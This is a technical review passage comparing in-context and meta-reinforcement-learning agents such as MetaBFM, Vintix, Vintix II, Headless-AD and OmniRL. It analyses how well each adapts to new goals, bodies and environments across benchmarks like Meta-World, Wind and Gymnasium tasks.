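| BFM | Familiar dynamics | Unfamiliar dynamics |
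|---|---|---|
| Trained without varying wind or gravity | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| Trained with varying wind and gravity | 132.7 | 151.6 |
| The same, with an estimate of the dynamics | 121.5 | 145.9 |

Without the estimate, a robot getting up from the ground sometimes braced itself against a wind that was not there and lost its balance. The estimate removed about 72% of the extra error from training on many environments when the dynamics were familiar, but reduced the error by only about 4% when they were unfamiliar.

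MetaBFM also has to collect its own training data. A BFM needs experience from all over its environment, but a BFM that collects its own data tends to settle into a narrow set of behaviours. MetaBFM therefore also trains on a novelty bonus, which is high for states unlike those it has already visited in the current trial and for transitions it predicted badly. The bonus resets with each new task, so the agent learns to explore at test time as well.

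The last component is ordinary reward from the designers' training tasks. MetaBFM's policy learns to maximise a mixture,

$$(1 - \alpha)\, Q_{\text{SF}} + \alpha\, Q_R,$$

where $Q_{\text{SF}} = \psi \cdot z$ is the BFM's score for an action. $Q_R$ is the expected future total of a second mixture, which gives a weight of $\beta$ to the designers' rewards and $1 - \beta$ to the novelty bonus. Training varies both settings and shows them to the policy, so whoever runs the finished agent can choose its mode:

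| Mode | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | How the goal reaches the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0 | 0 | Through the fitted $z$ |
| Exploration | 1 | 0 | It does not |
| Reward-following | 1 | 1 | Through the rewards in the policy's memory |

Reward-following mode is essentially RL². In zero-shot mode, the network multiplies its reward inputs by $\beta = 0$, so rewards can affect the policy only by changing $z$. The designers built in one of the two requirements for a retargetable search, a goal that is separate from everything else. But the policy produces an action from the situation and $z$ without comparing plans, which is closer to inner control with an adjustable target.

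On ColorGrid, a single trained MetaBFM avoided meta-RL's overfitting in zero-shot mode when there were few training rewards, and matched meta-RL in reward-following mode when there were many. When rewards were sparse, spending the first episodes in exploration mode and then switching to zero-shot mode worked better than using zero-shot mode throughout.

### Wind: a missing quarter of the circle

The Wind test goes further than ColorGrid by including goals in the quadrant that training left out. Training used 80 winds and 80 goals on a circle around the starting point. Each training task had three episodes of up to 75 steps.

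MetaBFM in reward-following mode did nearly as well as meta-RL on new goals in the three familiar quarters. Zero-shot mode did far better than meta-RL on goals in the missing quarter. It kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although its training trials had lasted only three episodes.

Meta-RL failed even though the rewards gave it enough information to find the goal. Outside a small disk around the goal, the reward at distance $d$ is $e^{-d}$, so a reward of 0.37 means the goal is one unit away. Three such readings, taken at points that are not in a line, locate the goal exactly. An agent that had learned to use the reward this way could have found a goal in any quarter within a few steps. Like RL² in the navigation tests of Xiong and colleagues, the meta-RL agent had apparently learned something tied to the directions it trained on.

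MetaBFM's success needs a similar qualification, because only the designers' rewards left out the upper-left quadrant. The novelty bonus encouraged the agent to go everywhere, and its made-up goals could reward it for being anywhere it had been. So it had probably practised moving into that quadrant, and at test time it had to work out that this was now the right thing to do. Zero-shot mode can draw on a much wider set of practised goals than reward-following mode can, but the Wind results do not show that it can reach a goal unlike any it has practised.

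The test also gives little evidence about whether the agent had identified the wind. In each direction, the agent can move up to 0.1 per step and the wind pushes it by up to 0.08. Even against the strongest headwind, the agent gains 0.02 per step and can cover the one unit to the goal in 50 of its 75 steps. An agent that knows where the goal is can therefore reach it without identifying the wind, by pushing towards the goal and correcting its course as it drifts. Smirnov and colleagues warn that the value of knowing a hidden wind may differ between a randomly moving agent and a trained policy, because the two visit different states.

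### Walker: trained only to walk

The second test used a simulated two-legged walker. Grigsby and colleagues generated 11,000 bodies with different proportions, joints, motors and friction with the ground. They trained on 10,000 and kept 1,000 for testing. The designers' only reward was for walking forward upright at 1 m/s or faster. Each body had two episodes.

They then tested the agents on the new bodies with six rewards. One was the original reward for walking, and two were for the closely related tasks of standing and running at 8 m/s. The other three were for walking backward, crouching, and walking in a crouch, which the designers had never rewarded.

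On walking, MetaBFM's reward-following mode did about as well as meta-RL, and its zero-shot mode was noticeably worse. On the three new behaviours, zero-shot mode did better than meta-RL, which did not follow the new rewards. Zero-shot mode also kept improving well beyond two episodes, the length of a training trial.

The agent could have done better than walking forward with little adaptation. For an upright walker, the reward for walking backward is 0 at a forward speed of 1 m/s, 0.5 at a standstill and 1 at a backward speed of 1 m/s, so the agent could have earned half the maximum just by stopping.

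However, this is a severe test of meta-RL. Every training task had the same reward function, so $c_r$ never varied and the agent never had to infer a new goal. It could use the rewards to judge how well it was walking in its current body, but during training it had no reason to use them to work out what it should be doing. It was much like the robot in the introduction that keeps walking forward whatever the reward. The failure shows that an agent can learn to adapt to 10,000 bodies without learning to adapt to new goals. It doesn't show how an agent trained on many reward functions would have done, but the ColorGrid results suggest that it would have done better.

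The test also shows a practical weakness in MetaBFM. Someone has to decide which kind of goal the agent faces, because zero-shot mode does worse on familiar goals and reward-following mode fails on unfamiliar ones. Grigsby and colleagues reported results for a few settings of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They point out that choosing between settings in real use would require either some validation tasks or a rule the agent could apply as it goes along.

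### Meta-World: new skills and a new reason to use old ones

Both of these tests used simple bodies and movements. Grigsby and colleagues then ran a harder test on ML45, a version of the Meta-World benchmark in which a robot arm trains on 45 kinds of task and is tested on five others. To save time, they started MetaBFM off with recordings from a meta-RL agent that had trained for several days.

MetaBFM in reward-following mode again matched meta-RL on the 45 training tasks, but it failed in both modes on the five held-out tasks. In zero-shot mode, its success rate stayed near zero even after 25 episodes, at every tested setting for how quickly it commits to an estimate of the goal. The held-out tasks combine a new reward with new objects and movements, so the failure could come from a bad $z$, a $\psi$ that was wrong for the new objects, or a policy not trained on the necessary movements.

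Grigsby and colleagues then isolated one of these possibilities. They kept all 50 environments, including the five held-out ones, but replaced the reward with one for moving the gripper to a hidden point. The reward rose steadily as the gripper approached the point and jumped to its maximum within 5 cm. They chose only points near places the gripper had reached in exploration mode, so MetaBFM had been able to practise the movement needed for every target.

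This time, zero-shot mode's success rate kept rising well beyond the two episodes of a training trial. Reward-following mode stayed near chance, even though the movement was simple. The policy had learned to use rewards to tell its 45 training tasks apart, which did not prepare it for a new reward in the same environment. The fitted $z$ did convey the new goal to the policy, as long as the policy had already learned how to reach it.

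The Meta-World results come from a single training run, whereas Grigsby and colleagues repeated their other experiments at least three times. The result is also limited to targets that the arm had already learned to reach. An intermediate test would reward a new combination of familiar movements, such as pushing a familiar object to a place that no training task had required.

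## One model across ten control domains (Vintix and Vintix II)

MetaBFM failed at the five skills that Meta-World reserves for testing, perhaps because 45 training skills are too few to learn from. In *Vintix* (2025) and *Vintix II* (2026), Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues trained single networks on a much wider mix of tasks, from controlling walking robots to heating buildings. Both networks performed well on slightly changed versions of familiar tasks, and Vintix II often reached new goal positions using skills from its training. But both made little progress on new skills when they had only reward to learn from.

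### Two kinds of new task for a robot arm

Meta-World consists of 50 skills for one simulated robot arm, and the original *Meta-World* paper defines several tests based on them. The simplest, ML1, uses a single skill, such as pushing an object to a target. The agent trains on 50 random combinations of object and goal positions and is then tested on 50 new ones. Its observations don't include the goal's coordinates, so it has to find the goal through reward.

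ML45, the test that MetaBFM failed, holds out five whole skills: picking an object out of a bin, closing a box, locking a door, unlocking a door, and inserting the gripper into a hole. *Meta-World+* describes the challenge as learning general skills and then combining them in new ways. *METTA* (2026) explains that researchers conventionally show the agent the goal's coordinates in ML45. Positions may change between episodes, but the skill stays the same. The agent therefore has to infer which skill the task requires, rather than the goal's location as in ML1.

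Polubarov and colleagues cite *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) and *AMAGO-2* (2024) for the argument that adapting to the five ML45 skills is unrealistic without extra information. One reason to agree is that the 39 numbers the arm observes don't identify the objects. They include the gripper's position, and they describe up to two objects, such as a lock or a box lid, only by position and orientation.

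The rewards are also similar across skills. Meta-World's designers built them from shared parts for reaching, grasping and placing, on a common scale from 0 to 10. In many tasks, the reward first rises when the gripper moves towards the object, whatever the arm must do next. So the agent may have to handle the object in roughly the right way before it can learn anything about the skill from the rewards.

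The rewards contain enough information in the long run, because the designers shaped them so that an ordinary RL algorithm could learn each skill separately. Learning a new skill within a few episodes is the difficult part. An agent has only 45 examples of what a skill can be, however many positions it trains on. Still, the designers expected varied positions to help by making the skills overlap. For example, closing a drawer and pushing a block are nearly the same task in some arrangements.

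Differences in reward size can also make the training skills too easy to recognise. Grigsby and colleagues note that a later version of Meta-World put rewards on a more consistent scale because their size had indirectly revealed the task. An agent that learned to recognise skills this way would have learned nothing useful for a new skill.

### Vintix

Vintix trained on 87 tasks in four domains:

- the 45 Meta-World training skills;
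- 11 tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, most of them about making a simulated body move or balance;
- 15 tasks for a pair of robot hands, from a benchmark called Bi-DexHands;
- 16 versions of Industrial-Benchmark, a simulated plant with some of the difficulties of running a gas or wind turbine.

It is a form of Algorithm Distillation, but recording real learning histories for so many tasks would have been expensive. Polubarov and colleagues imitated them by adding noise to the actions of an expert policy $\pi_D$:

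$$a = (1 - \epsilon)\, \pi_D(s) + \epsilon\, u,$$

where $u$ is a random action and $\epsilon$ falls from 1 to 0 over the recording. The behaviour starts out random and ends up expert, so the returns rise much as they would for a learner. But the expert knows the task from the beginning, so the recordings contain no deliberate search for the goal.

A transformer with about 300 million parameters then learned to predict the next action from up to 8,192 past steps, or about 80 Meta-World episodes. The results use a normalised score:

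$$\text{score} = \frac{R_{\text{agent}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{expert}} - R_{\text{random}}}.$$

A score of 0 matches random play, and 1 matches the expert. Starting with an empty context, Vintix eventually averaged 0.97 on the MuJoCo training tasks and 0.95 on those from Meta-World. The same network trained only on expert behaviour levelled off at about 0.8. A version trained without rewards also did worse, and it improved more slowly on Meta-World, so Vintix was using the rewards. The Meta-World goals moved between episodes, so Vintix can't have succeeded there just by returning to where it had found reward before.

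Vintix also handled unseen physical settings. On the MuJoCo bodies, Polubarov and colleagues raised or lowered gravity by 10% and gave the surrounding fluid a viscosity of 0.05 or 0.1 instead of 0. Vintix still came close to the expert's performance but needed more episodes. Industrial-Benchmark has a setpoint, a number that affects the plant's behaviour and its randomness. Vintix trained on setpoints from 0 to 75 and scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on setpoints from 80 to 100. These parametric variations are outside the training range but mild, and as the windy grid showed, an agent can sometimes cope with a change without identifying it.

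Vintix did much worse on tasks that required new skills. It reached 47% of the expert's score on Door-Unlock, although a table in the same paper gives only 21%. On Door-Open-Inward, a two-handed task, it stayed at about 31%. That steady score suggests that some practised movements happened to be useful, but not that the agent was learning from the rewards. Vintix did no better than random on Bin-Picking, and on Hand-Kettle it scored −0.99, about as far below random play as the expert was above it.

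Polubarov and colleagues concluded that Vintix could not yet handle significantly new tasks. They pointed out that earlier studies of in-context RL had used far more training tasks, even in toy environments.

### Training a network to predict the expert

For Vintix II they replaced Algorithm Distillation with the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), a method that Lee and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each training example has three parts:

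1. a context $C$ of observations, actions and rewards from one task, in shuffled order;
2. a separate observation $o_q$ from the same task;
3. the action $a^\star$ that an expert in that task would take on seeing $o_q$.

The network learns to predict the third part from the other two. In the original method, the loss is

$$\ell(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid o_q, C).$$

An Algorithm Distillation network learns to continue a history, so after a mediocre one it should act only slightly better, whereas a DPT network learns to give the expert's action even when the context is full of poor actions.

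The network isn't told which task it is in. As with Algorithm Distillation, the policy that minimises the loss averages over the training tasks $M$ that fit the evidence, but each task now contributes its expert's action:

$$\pi^\star(a \mid o_q, C) = \sum_M P(M \mid o_q, C)\, \pi_M^{\text{expert}}(a \mid o_q).$$

Sampling an action from this policy amounts to drawing a task according to its probability given the evidence, then acting as that task's expert would. This is posterior sampling, which Zintgraf and colleagues contrasted with Bayes-optimal exploration.

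For example, suppose an agent stands at a fork, and the goal is on the left in half the training tasks and on the right in the other half. Reaching the goal gives a reward 80% of the time. With an empty context, the agent goes left with probability 0.5. If it goes left and receives no reward, the probability that the goal is on the left falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

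The agent now goes left one time in six. It explores because it is uncertain, even though the training data contained only expert answers.

Posterior sampling usually keeps one guess for a whole episode, but Vintix II draws a new one for every action, so it could start moving left and then turn back. The sum also includes only training tasks, so a new goal has zero probability, as in the four-by-four grid. Any success on a new task must come from how the real network generalises.

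Robot actions are continuous, which creates another difficulty. Vintix learned by minimising squared error, and the best answer under squared error is an average. At the fork, the average of left and right is straight ahead, into the wall. Vintix II uses a technique called flow matching instead. In training, it receives a mixture of random noise $x_0$ and the expert's action,

$$x_t = (1 - t)\, x_0 + t\, a^\star,$$

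and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the action, $a^\star - x_0$. At test time, it starts from fresh noise and follows its predictions in 32 small steps. Some starting points lead to "left" and others to "right", with few in between.

To check whether the network behaved like posterior sampling, Polubarov and colleagues sampled 100 actions for the same observation with contexts of different lengths. The actions varied widely when the context was empty, and the spread narrowed steadily as the context grew to 500 steps. But these steps came from an expert, so the network could have narrowed its choices based on the expert's actions, without using the rewards.

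### How new the held-out tasks were

Vintix II has 928 million parameters and was trained on 209 tasks from ten domains. Polubarov and colleagues held out 46 more tasks from nine of those domains. For the tenth, MuJoCo, they again changed gravity and viscosity.

The network was tested from a cold start and with a prompt. In the cold start, the context is empty at first and fills with the network's own actions and the resulting rewards. In the prompted test, the context contains 2,500 steps of expert play from the new task. Only the cold start shows whether rewards can give the network a new goal, because in the prompted test the network could copy the expert's actions without using the rewards.

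The table gives the lowest and highest task scores in each domain:

| Domain and number of held-out tasks | What was new | Cold start | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo (11 altered tasks) | Gravity and viscosity | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Industrial-Benchmark (5) | Setpoints of 80–100, after 0–75 in training | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| SinerGym, indoor climate control (11) | Mixed weather, after hot and cool weather in the same types of building | −0.1 to 1.2 | 0.7 to 1.2 |
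| CityLearn, home energy use (4) | The last two months of two year-long simulations | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| MetaDrive, driving (4) | New road layouts made of familiar kinds of segment | 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| ControlGym, control of physical systems (3) | Another aircraft, another cable and a Schrödinger equation | −4.5 to 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Kinetix, two-dimensional physics puzzles (6) | New puzzles, some with a close relative in training | 0.0 to 1.0 | −0.1 to 1.0 |
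| HumEnv, a simulated humanoid (3) | New poses and movements for the same body | 0.0 to 0.2 | 0.0 to 0.2 |
| Meta-World (5) | The ML45 test skills | 0.0 to 0.6 | 0.0 to 1.0 |
| Bi-DexHands (5, of which 4 could run) | New skills for two hands | −1.3 to 0.3 | −1.2 to 0.3 |

In the first five rows, the conditions change but the goal stays the same. A car still has to follow the road, and a heating system still has to keep a building comfortable without wasting energy. An agent can do well on these tasks without learning a new goal from its rewards.

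Polubarov and colleagues report that the cold start did about as well as the prompted test in eight of the ten domains and fell behind only on Meta-World and Bi-DexHands. But the eight include domains where neither test went well, which weakens the evidence that reward can replace demonstrations. The summary also leaves out large differences on single tasks, such as the Schrödinger equation, where the network scored 1.0 with demonstrations and −4.5 without them.

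HumEnv is the clearest test of new rewards, because the body and its physics are the same in every task. The three held-out tasks were to hold a T-pose, to rotate and to do the splits. From a cold start, the network scored 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0, and demonstrations did not help. The rotation task may not have been new, since the paper's tables list it as both a training task and a test task. The low scores can't be due only to unfamiliar rewards, because the network had never learned to control this body well. It also scored 0.0 on two of its 12 training tasks, standing on its head and raising its arms.

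Kinetix also tests whether the network can infer a goal. The agent earns reward by making one particular shape touch another, and loses reward if the first shape touches certain others. Colours normally identify these shapes, but Polubarov and colleagues removed them so that the network would have to work out the reward from its context. The network solved one of the six new puzzles, a robot arm task that closely resembled three training tasks. On the other five it scored 0.4 or less, with or without demonstrations.

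### New skills from reward and from demonstrations

The five Meta-World skills show most clearly how much demonstrations can add:

| Held-out skill | Vintix, cold start | Vintix II, cold start | Vintix II, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locking a door | 0.35 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Unlocking a door | 0.21 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Inserting the gripper into a hole | 0.19 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Picking an object out of a bin | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
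| Closing a box | −0.04 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

From a cold start, the average rose only from 0.14 for Vintix to 0.18 for Vintix II. The comparison is rough because Polubarov and colleagues also changed how the goals moved. A small gain still makes sense, since all 122 additional training tasks came from six new domains and gave Vintix II no more arm skills to learn from than Vintix had.

With expert demonstrations in its context, Vintix II almost matched the expert on three of the five skills, but the demonstrations were not enough for the bin and the box. The model could therefore produce the right movements for the three skills, but it did not find them from reward. It may not have learned them in training either, since the demonstrations also show which action to take in each position.

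The held-out Bi-DexHands tasks were three door tasks, a kettle task and a hand-over. The only door task in training was closing a door inward. From a cold start, Vintix II scored −1.3 on closing a door outward, well below random play. It may have reused movements from the training task that were wrong for the new one, and the low rewards did not make it stop.

### New goal positions for familiar skills

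The best evidence of retargeting comes from the 45 familiar Meta-World skills. Polubarov and colleagues kept each goal in the same place between episodes and used separate sets of goals for training and testing. Most skills had 15 recordings, so if each recording had a single goal, training covered only about 15 goals per skill. Vintix II scored 85% on new goals from a cold start, 3 percentage points more than REGENT, an earlier agent that had 100 episodes of expert demonstrations in which to look up similar situations.

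The 85% figure is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results. The plain average of the scores listed for the 45 skills is about 71%. The network matched the expert on 19 skills and did no better than random play on five, including pushing a coffee mug and inserting a peg.

With demonstrations, the model reached the expert's level on all 45 tasks. It could therefore perform all of these skills, so its failures from a cold start must have come from not working out the task or the goal. Polubarov and colleagues also suspect poor exploration, describing such models as good at using what they have found but limited at finding it. The training data may be partly responsible, since it contains random and expert movement but no examples of systematic search.

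These held-out rewards probably fall inside the training range, because Meta-World draws a skill's goals from a fixed region. The result also depends on whether the network could see the goal's coordinates. Polubarov and colleagues describe the test as equivalent to ML1, which hides the coordinates, but the change they describe keeps the goal still rather than hiding it. If the coordinates were visible, the network needed reward only to recognise the skill.

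### Why the model cannot enter an eleventh domain

Vintix II uses one transformer for all ten domains, but each group of tasks with the same input and output format has its own encoder and decoder. The encoder is a small network that converts observations, actions and rewards into fixed-length vectors for the transformer. The decoder turns the transformer's output into an action.

The fifth Bi-DexHands task, passing an object from one hand to the other, has no matching group. Each observation has 398 numbers and each action has 40, a combination that no training task shares. The network had no encoder for the task, so Polubarov and colleagues recorded a score of 0 without running it.

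Padding the observations with zeros to fit an existing encoder would not solve the problem, because an encoder's weights depend on what each number meant in training. If a number that used to be the height of a gripper is now the temperature of a room, the transformer receives a misleading description of the situation. A new encoder with random weights would be no better, because the transformer was never trained on its output. Training the new encoder would help, but then the agent would no longer be adapting with its weights fixed. Polubarov and colleagues acknowledge that current models of this kind cannot transfer to entirely unseen domains.

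Separate encoders can also make familiar domains easier than they look. Seven of the 11 MuJoCo tasks have an input and output format that no other MuJoCo task shares, so the choice of encoder identifies the task before the agent has received any reward. This may be why Vintix II performed almost as well as the expert in its first episode on MuJoCo training tasks. On Meta-World, where all the skills share one format, the network has to identify the task from its context.

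### Headless-AD, a partial remedy

Headless-AD, the redesigned network from Sinii and colleagues that copes with new controls in Dark Room, removes part of this barrier. An ordinary network has one output for each action, which fixes both the number of actions and their meanings. Headless-AD has no such output layer. In training, it learns to produce a vector $\hat{e}$ that is closest to the random label $e_a$ of the correct action, using a loss of the form

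$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(\hat{e} \cdot e_a / \tau)}{\sum_b \exp(\hat{e} \cdot e_b / \tau)},$$

where the sum runs over all available actions and $\tau$ controls how sharply the network distinguishes between them.

The context begins with a list of the available labels, which lets the network choose an action it has not yet tried. The labels are at right angles to one another, so a vector that points towards one action doesn't partly point towards another.

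Sinii and colleagues trained Headless-AD on bandits with 4 to 20 arms and tested it on up to 50. They scaled the results so that 0 means random pulling and 1 matches Thompson sampling, the bandit version of posterior sampling that generated the training data. They then removed each feature in turn:

| Version | 20 arms | 50 arms |
|---|---|---|
| Headless-AD | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Without the list of labels | 0.91 | 0.55 |
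| With labels not at right angles | 0.85 | 0.52 |

The choice of loss also affected the results. When the network was trained to match the correct label with squared error, it tried only about two arms on average instead of 19. In Dark Room, its success rate across the different action sets fell from 87% to 25%.

Headless-AD labels actions with directions at right angles to one another, but a space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ of these. If there are more actions than dimensions, some labels can't be at right angles to all the others. Headless-AD also needs a list of discrete actions to choose from, whereas the Vintix tasks call for continuous ones, such as how far to move a gripper. It doesn't change how the agent processes observations, so an agent that could use any set of actions would still need an encoder that fits what it observes.

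## Agents trained on randomised environments and tested on unrelated ones

Vintix II's encoders tie it to what each number meant in training. One way around this is to scramble the numbers differently in every training task, so that the network has to work out what they mean from experience. It may then be able to do the same in an environment unlike any it trained on. Generally Learning Agents and OmniRL both use this idea and improve, with fixed weights, in environments unrelated to their training. They are the strongest evidence against the pattern in which agents adapt to new goals but not to new environments, though neither matches an ordinary RL algorithm in every environment.

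### Scrambling a robot's senses

*Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) introduced Generally Learning Agents (GLAs). As in Algorithm Distillation, a transformer learns to predict the actions in recorded learning histories. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard RL method, generated the histories, and the main ones came from Ant, the simulated four-legged robot.

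The new step is to multiply the recorded observations and actions by random matrices, known as random projections. Each new set of matrices makes a new task. For example, suppose that a cart has to balance a pole and observes two numbers, the pole's tilt (positive to the right) and its speed. Two of the random matrices might be

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

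In the task that uses $A$, the pole leans right and is momentarily still. In the task that uses $B$, it leans left. The network receives

$$A \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad B \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The input is the same in both tasks, but the cart should move right in one and left in the other. No fixed response to $(1, 1)$ works in both, so training can't store one in the weights. The network has to use its context, which records how the numbers changed after each action and what reward followed. Both matrices can be inverted, so no information is lost. Each task also transforms the actions in the same way, so if one task multiplies the cart's push by 1 and another by −1, the same output moves the cart in opposite directions.

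The projections also put every robot into the same format, with 64 numbers for observations and 16 for actions, so a network trained on Ant can run on a body with different sensors and motors.

However, every scrambled version of Ant has the same body, physics and reward. A network could in principle estimate the scrambling matrices, undo them and walk as usual, which would be task inference with the matrices as the unknown. Testing it on other bodies is the only way to tell whether it learned anything broader.

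### Skipping ahead in the recordings

GLAs also skip some of the policies in the learning histories. PPO improves its policy through many updates. With a gap of three, a training sequence contains some experience from the starting policy, then some from the policy three updates later, and so on. The network learns to predict the actions of a policy three updates ahead of the last one in its context, so it should improve faster than PPO did.

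In his doctoral thesis, *Automating AI Research*, Kirsch (2025) reports that a larger gap sped up learning in a three-by-three grid world. In the extreme case, where every target action came from the best policy in the data, a network trained on a single task simply learned the solution, much as expert distillation did in the Algorithm Distillation experiments.

Without projections, the agents behaved like the others in this report. An agent trained only to run forward as an ant did not learn to run backward when the reward changed. An agent trained on both directions usually picked the right one, but in some runs it settled on the wrong one. Kirsch suspects that in those runs it was choosing actions based on the states it had reached, regardless of the rewards.

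### From Ant to Reacher, HalfCheetah and Cartpole

With the projections, an agent trained only on scrambled versions of Ant improved from episode to episode in the half-cheetah environment, in Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole, and in Reacher, where an arm moves its tip to a target. It tended to learn from fewer steps than PPO but levelled off early at a much lower return.

Some of these gains are very small. On the half-cheetah, the returns in Kirsch's chart rise but stay between about −200 and −100, while PPO reaches roughly 2,000. The standard half-cheetah reward is the robot's forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of its six squared motor commands. Random commands between −1 and 1 have an average square of 1/3, so over an episode of 1,000 steps they cost about

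$$0.1 \times 6 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1000 = 200.$$

A robot that stood still would score about 0, so the agent could have improved by learning to move its joints less, without learning to run. On Cartpole, its returns stay between about 250 and 400 out of a possible 1,000.

Kirsch and colleagues described the cross-environment results as early and suggested longer contexts as one way to improve them. The results show that the agent's behaviour improved in response to rewards or observations from an unfamiliar body, but not that the agent could learn a skilled movement.

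### Worlds made from random tables

In *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) generated their training environments from scratch. Their generator, AnyMDP, produces small worlds with 16 to 128 states and five actions. Each world is essentially a table listing where every action can lead from every state and what reward follows. They trained an agent called OmniRL on these worlds, and the work first appeared under that name.

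If every entry in the table were independent and random, most worlds would be too easy, since an agent could stumble on the best states by chance. AnyMDP therefore builds each world in stages:

1. It puts the states in a random order, from least to most valuable, and picks starting states near the bottom.
2. It picks states that end the episode, some of them pitfalls. Only the top state can be a goal.
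3. It draws random transition probabilities with two constraints. No action can jump far up the order, and random play tends to move down.
4. It divides these probabilities among the five actions, so that some actions lead upward more often than others.
5. It adds random rewards that generally favour higher states.
6. It rejects worlds that fail certain checks, for example if the best policy spends nearly all its time in a few states.

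The third stage makes valuable states rare. Suppose random play moves up one state a quarter of the time and down one state three quarters of the time. In the long run, each state gets a third as many visits as the one below it, so a state ten places above another gets $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ times fewer visits. An agent has to build on what it has already found to reach the valuable states.

The rewards can also mislead an agent that looks only one step ahead. They include a term $v(s) - v(s')$, where $v$ assigns a random number to each state. This term makes some moves look good and others bad, but over a whole path the intermediate values cancel, leaving $v(\text{first}) - v(\text{last})$.

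Because the generator knows the whole table, value iteration can find the best action in every state. Wang, Shao and colleagues recorded several kinds of behaviour, including random play, short-sighted play, optimal play and two RL algorithms as they learned. They trained a network to predict the optimal action at every step, whatever the recorded player had done. Vintix II learned in a similar way, except that here every step of a recording is a training example. The main training set had 512,000 worlds and about six billion steps.

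The states are numbered in a random order in each world, so "state 37" might be next to a goal in one world and next to a pitfall in another. Like the random projections, this prevents the network from learning a fixed response to an observation.

### Cliffs, ice and a pendulum

The test environments included several from Gymnasium, a library of standard RL problems. In Cliff Walking, the agent must cross a grid without stepping off a cliff. In Frozen Lake, it must avoid holes in the ice, and in the slippery version it moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. OmniRL was not trained on any of these environments or on Dark Room.

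OmniRL accepts only a state number of up to 128, so Wang, Shao and colleagues had to convert continuous environments by hand. For Pendulum, where the agent swings a rod upright, they divided the continuous observations into a grid of 60 cells and gave the agent only the number of the cell it was in. When an environment had fewer than five actions, they assigned the spare outputs to valid actions.

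OmniRL can learn from rewards in an unfamiliar environment, but its designers first adjusted those rewards to suit it, and found that the adjustment mattered. In the non-slippery Frozen Lake, for example, the agent lost 1 for falling into a hole and 0.05 for every ordinary step.

The table compares OmniRL with PPO and with Q-learning, a textbook method that stores a value for every state and action. Random play scores 0% and optimal play 100%. The number in brackets is how many steps the agent took to come within 1% of its best result.

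| Environment | OmniRL | Q-learning | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking | 100% (3,000) | 100% (3,100) | 96% (99,300) |
| Frozen Lake, not slippery | 100% (300) | 95% (23,600) | 97% (18,200) |
| Frozen Lake, slippery | 80% (7,700) | 96% (208,000) | 96% (73,600) |
| Pendulum, weak gravity | 91% (8,000) | 95% (22,000) | 99% (198,000) |
| Pendulum, normal gravity | 73% (33,000) | 90% (2,000,000) | 98% (186,000) |
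| Dark Room, 10 by 10 | 92% (2,800) | 89% (31,100) | 92% (15,700) |

OmniRL usually learned much faster than the other two, but its performance levelled off lower on the slippery lake and the pendulum. Dividing the pendulum's observations into 60 cells doesn't explain the shortfall, because PPO reached 98% on the same 60-cell version.

OmniRL is also slower than a specialist could be. It needed about 1,500 steps in an eight-by-eight Dark Room, whereas an agent given the rules of the room could start in a corner, visit all 64 cells in 63 moves, and then return to wherever it found the reward. OmniRL starts without the information that its states form a room, or that a given action always moves it in the same direction.

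The training worlds still affected what it could learn. Wang, Shao and colleagues trained the same design on Garnet, an older generator of random tables in which no state ends an episode and valuable states are easier to reach by chance. That version scored 63% on Cliff Walking, 31% on the slippery lake and 0% on Pendulum. When they plotted the Gymnasium environments in the same way as AnyMDP's worlds, they found that the most valuable states in both were the hardest to reach by random play. The test environments were therefore similar in overall structure to AnyMDP's training worlds, though unrelated in content.

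### From recognising tasks to learning them

The number of training worlds also made a large difference. Wang, Shao and colleagues trained separate networks on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 128,000 worlds of 16 states, always with 128,000 recordings in total. They measured the network's error $L_t$ in predicting the optimal action after $t$ steps of experience, and calculated the gain from experience as

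$$d_t = 1 - \frac{L_t}{L_0}.$$

A gain of 80% means that experience removed four fifths of the initial error.

| Training worlds | Best gain, training worlds | Best gain, new worlds | Steps to 80%, training worlds | Steps to 80%, new worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Over 81% | 18% | 880 | Not reached |
| 1,000 | Over 65% | 38% | Not reached | Not reached |
| 10,000 | 87% | 84% | 2,400 | 3,900 |
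| 128,000 | 85% | 85% | 5,200 | 5,100 |

When trained on 100 worlds, the network adapted quickly to those worlds but gained little from experience in new ones. It had apparently memorised the training worlds and was using its context to recognise which one it was in. When trained on 128,000, it took about six times as long to adapt to a training world, but did as well in a new world as in a training one. With 10,000 training worlds or fewer, training for too long worsened performance on new worlds even as performance on training worlds kept improving.

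A rough calculation shows why general learning takes longer. Picking out one of 100 known worlds requires about 6.6 bits of information, since $2^{6.6} \approx 100$. Picking out one of 128,000 requires only about 17 bits, but the network would have to store all of them. If it can't store them, the agent has to learn the new world from scratch. A world with 16 states and five actions has 80 state-action pairs, and because the outcomes are random, the agent may have to try each pair several times.

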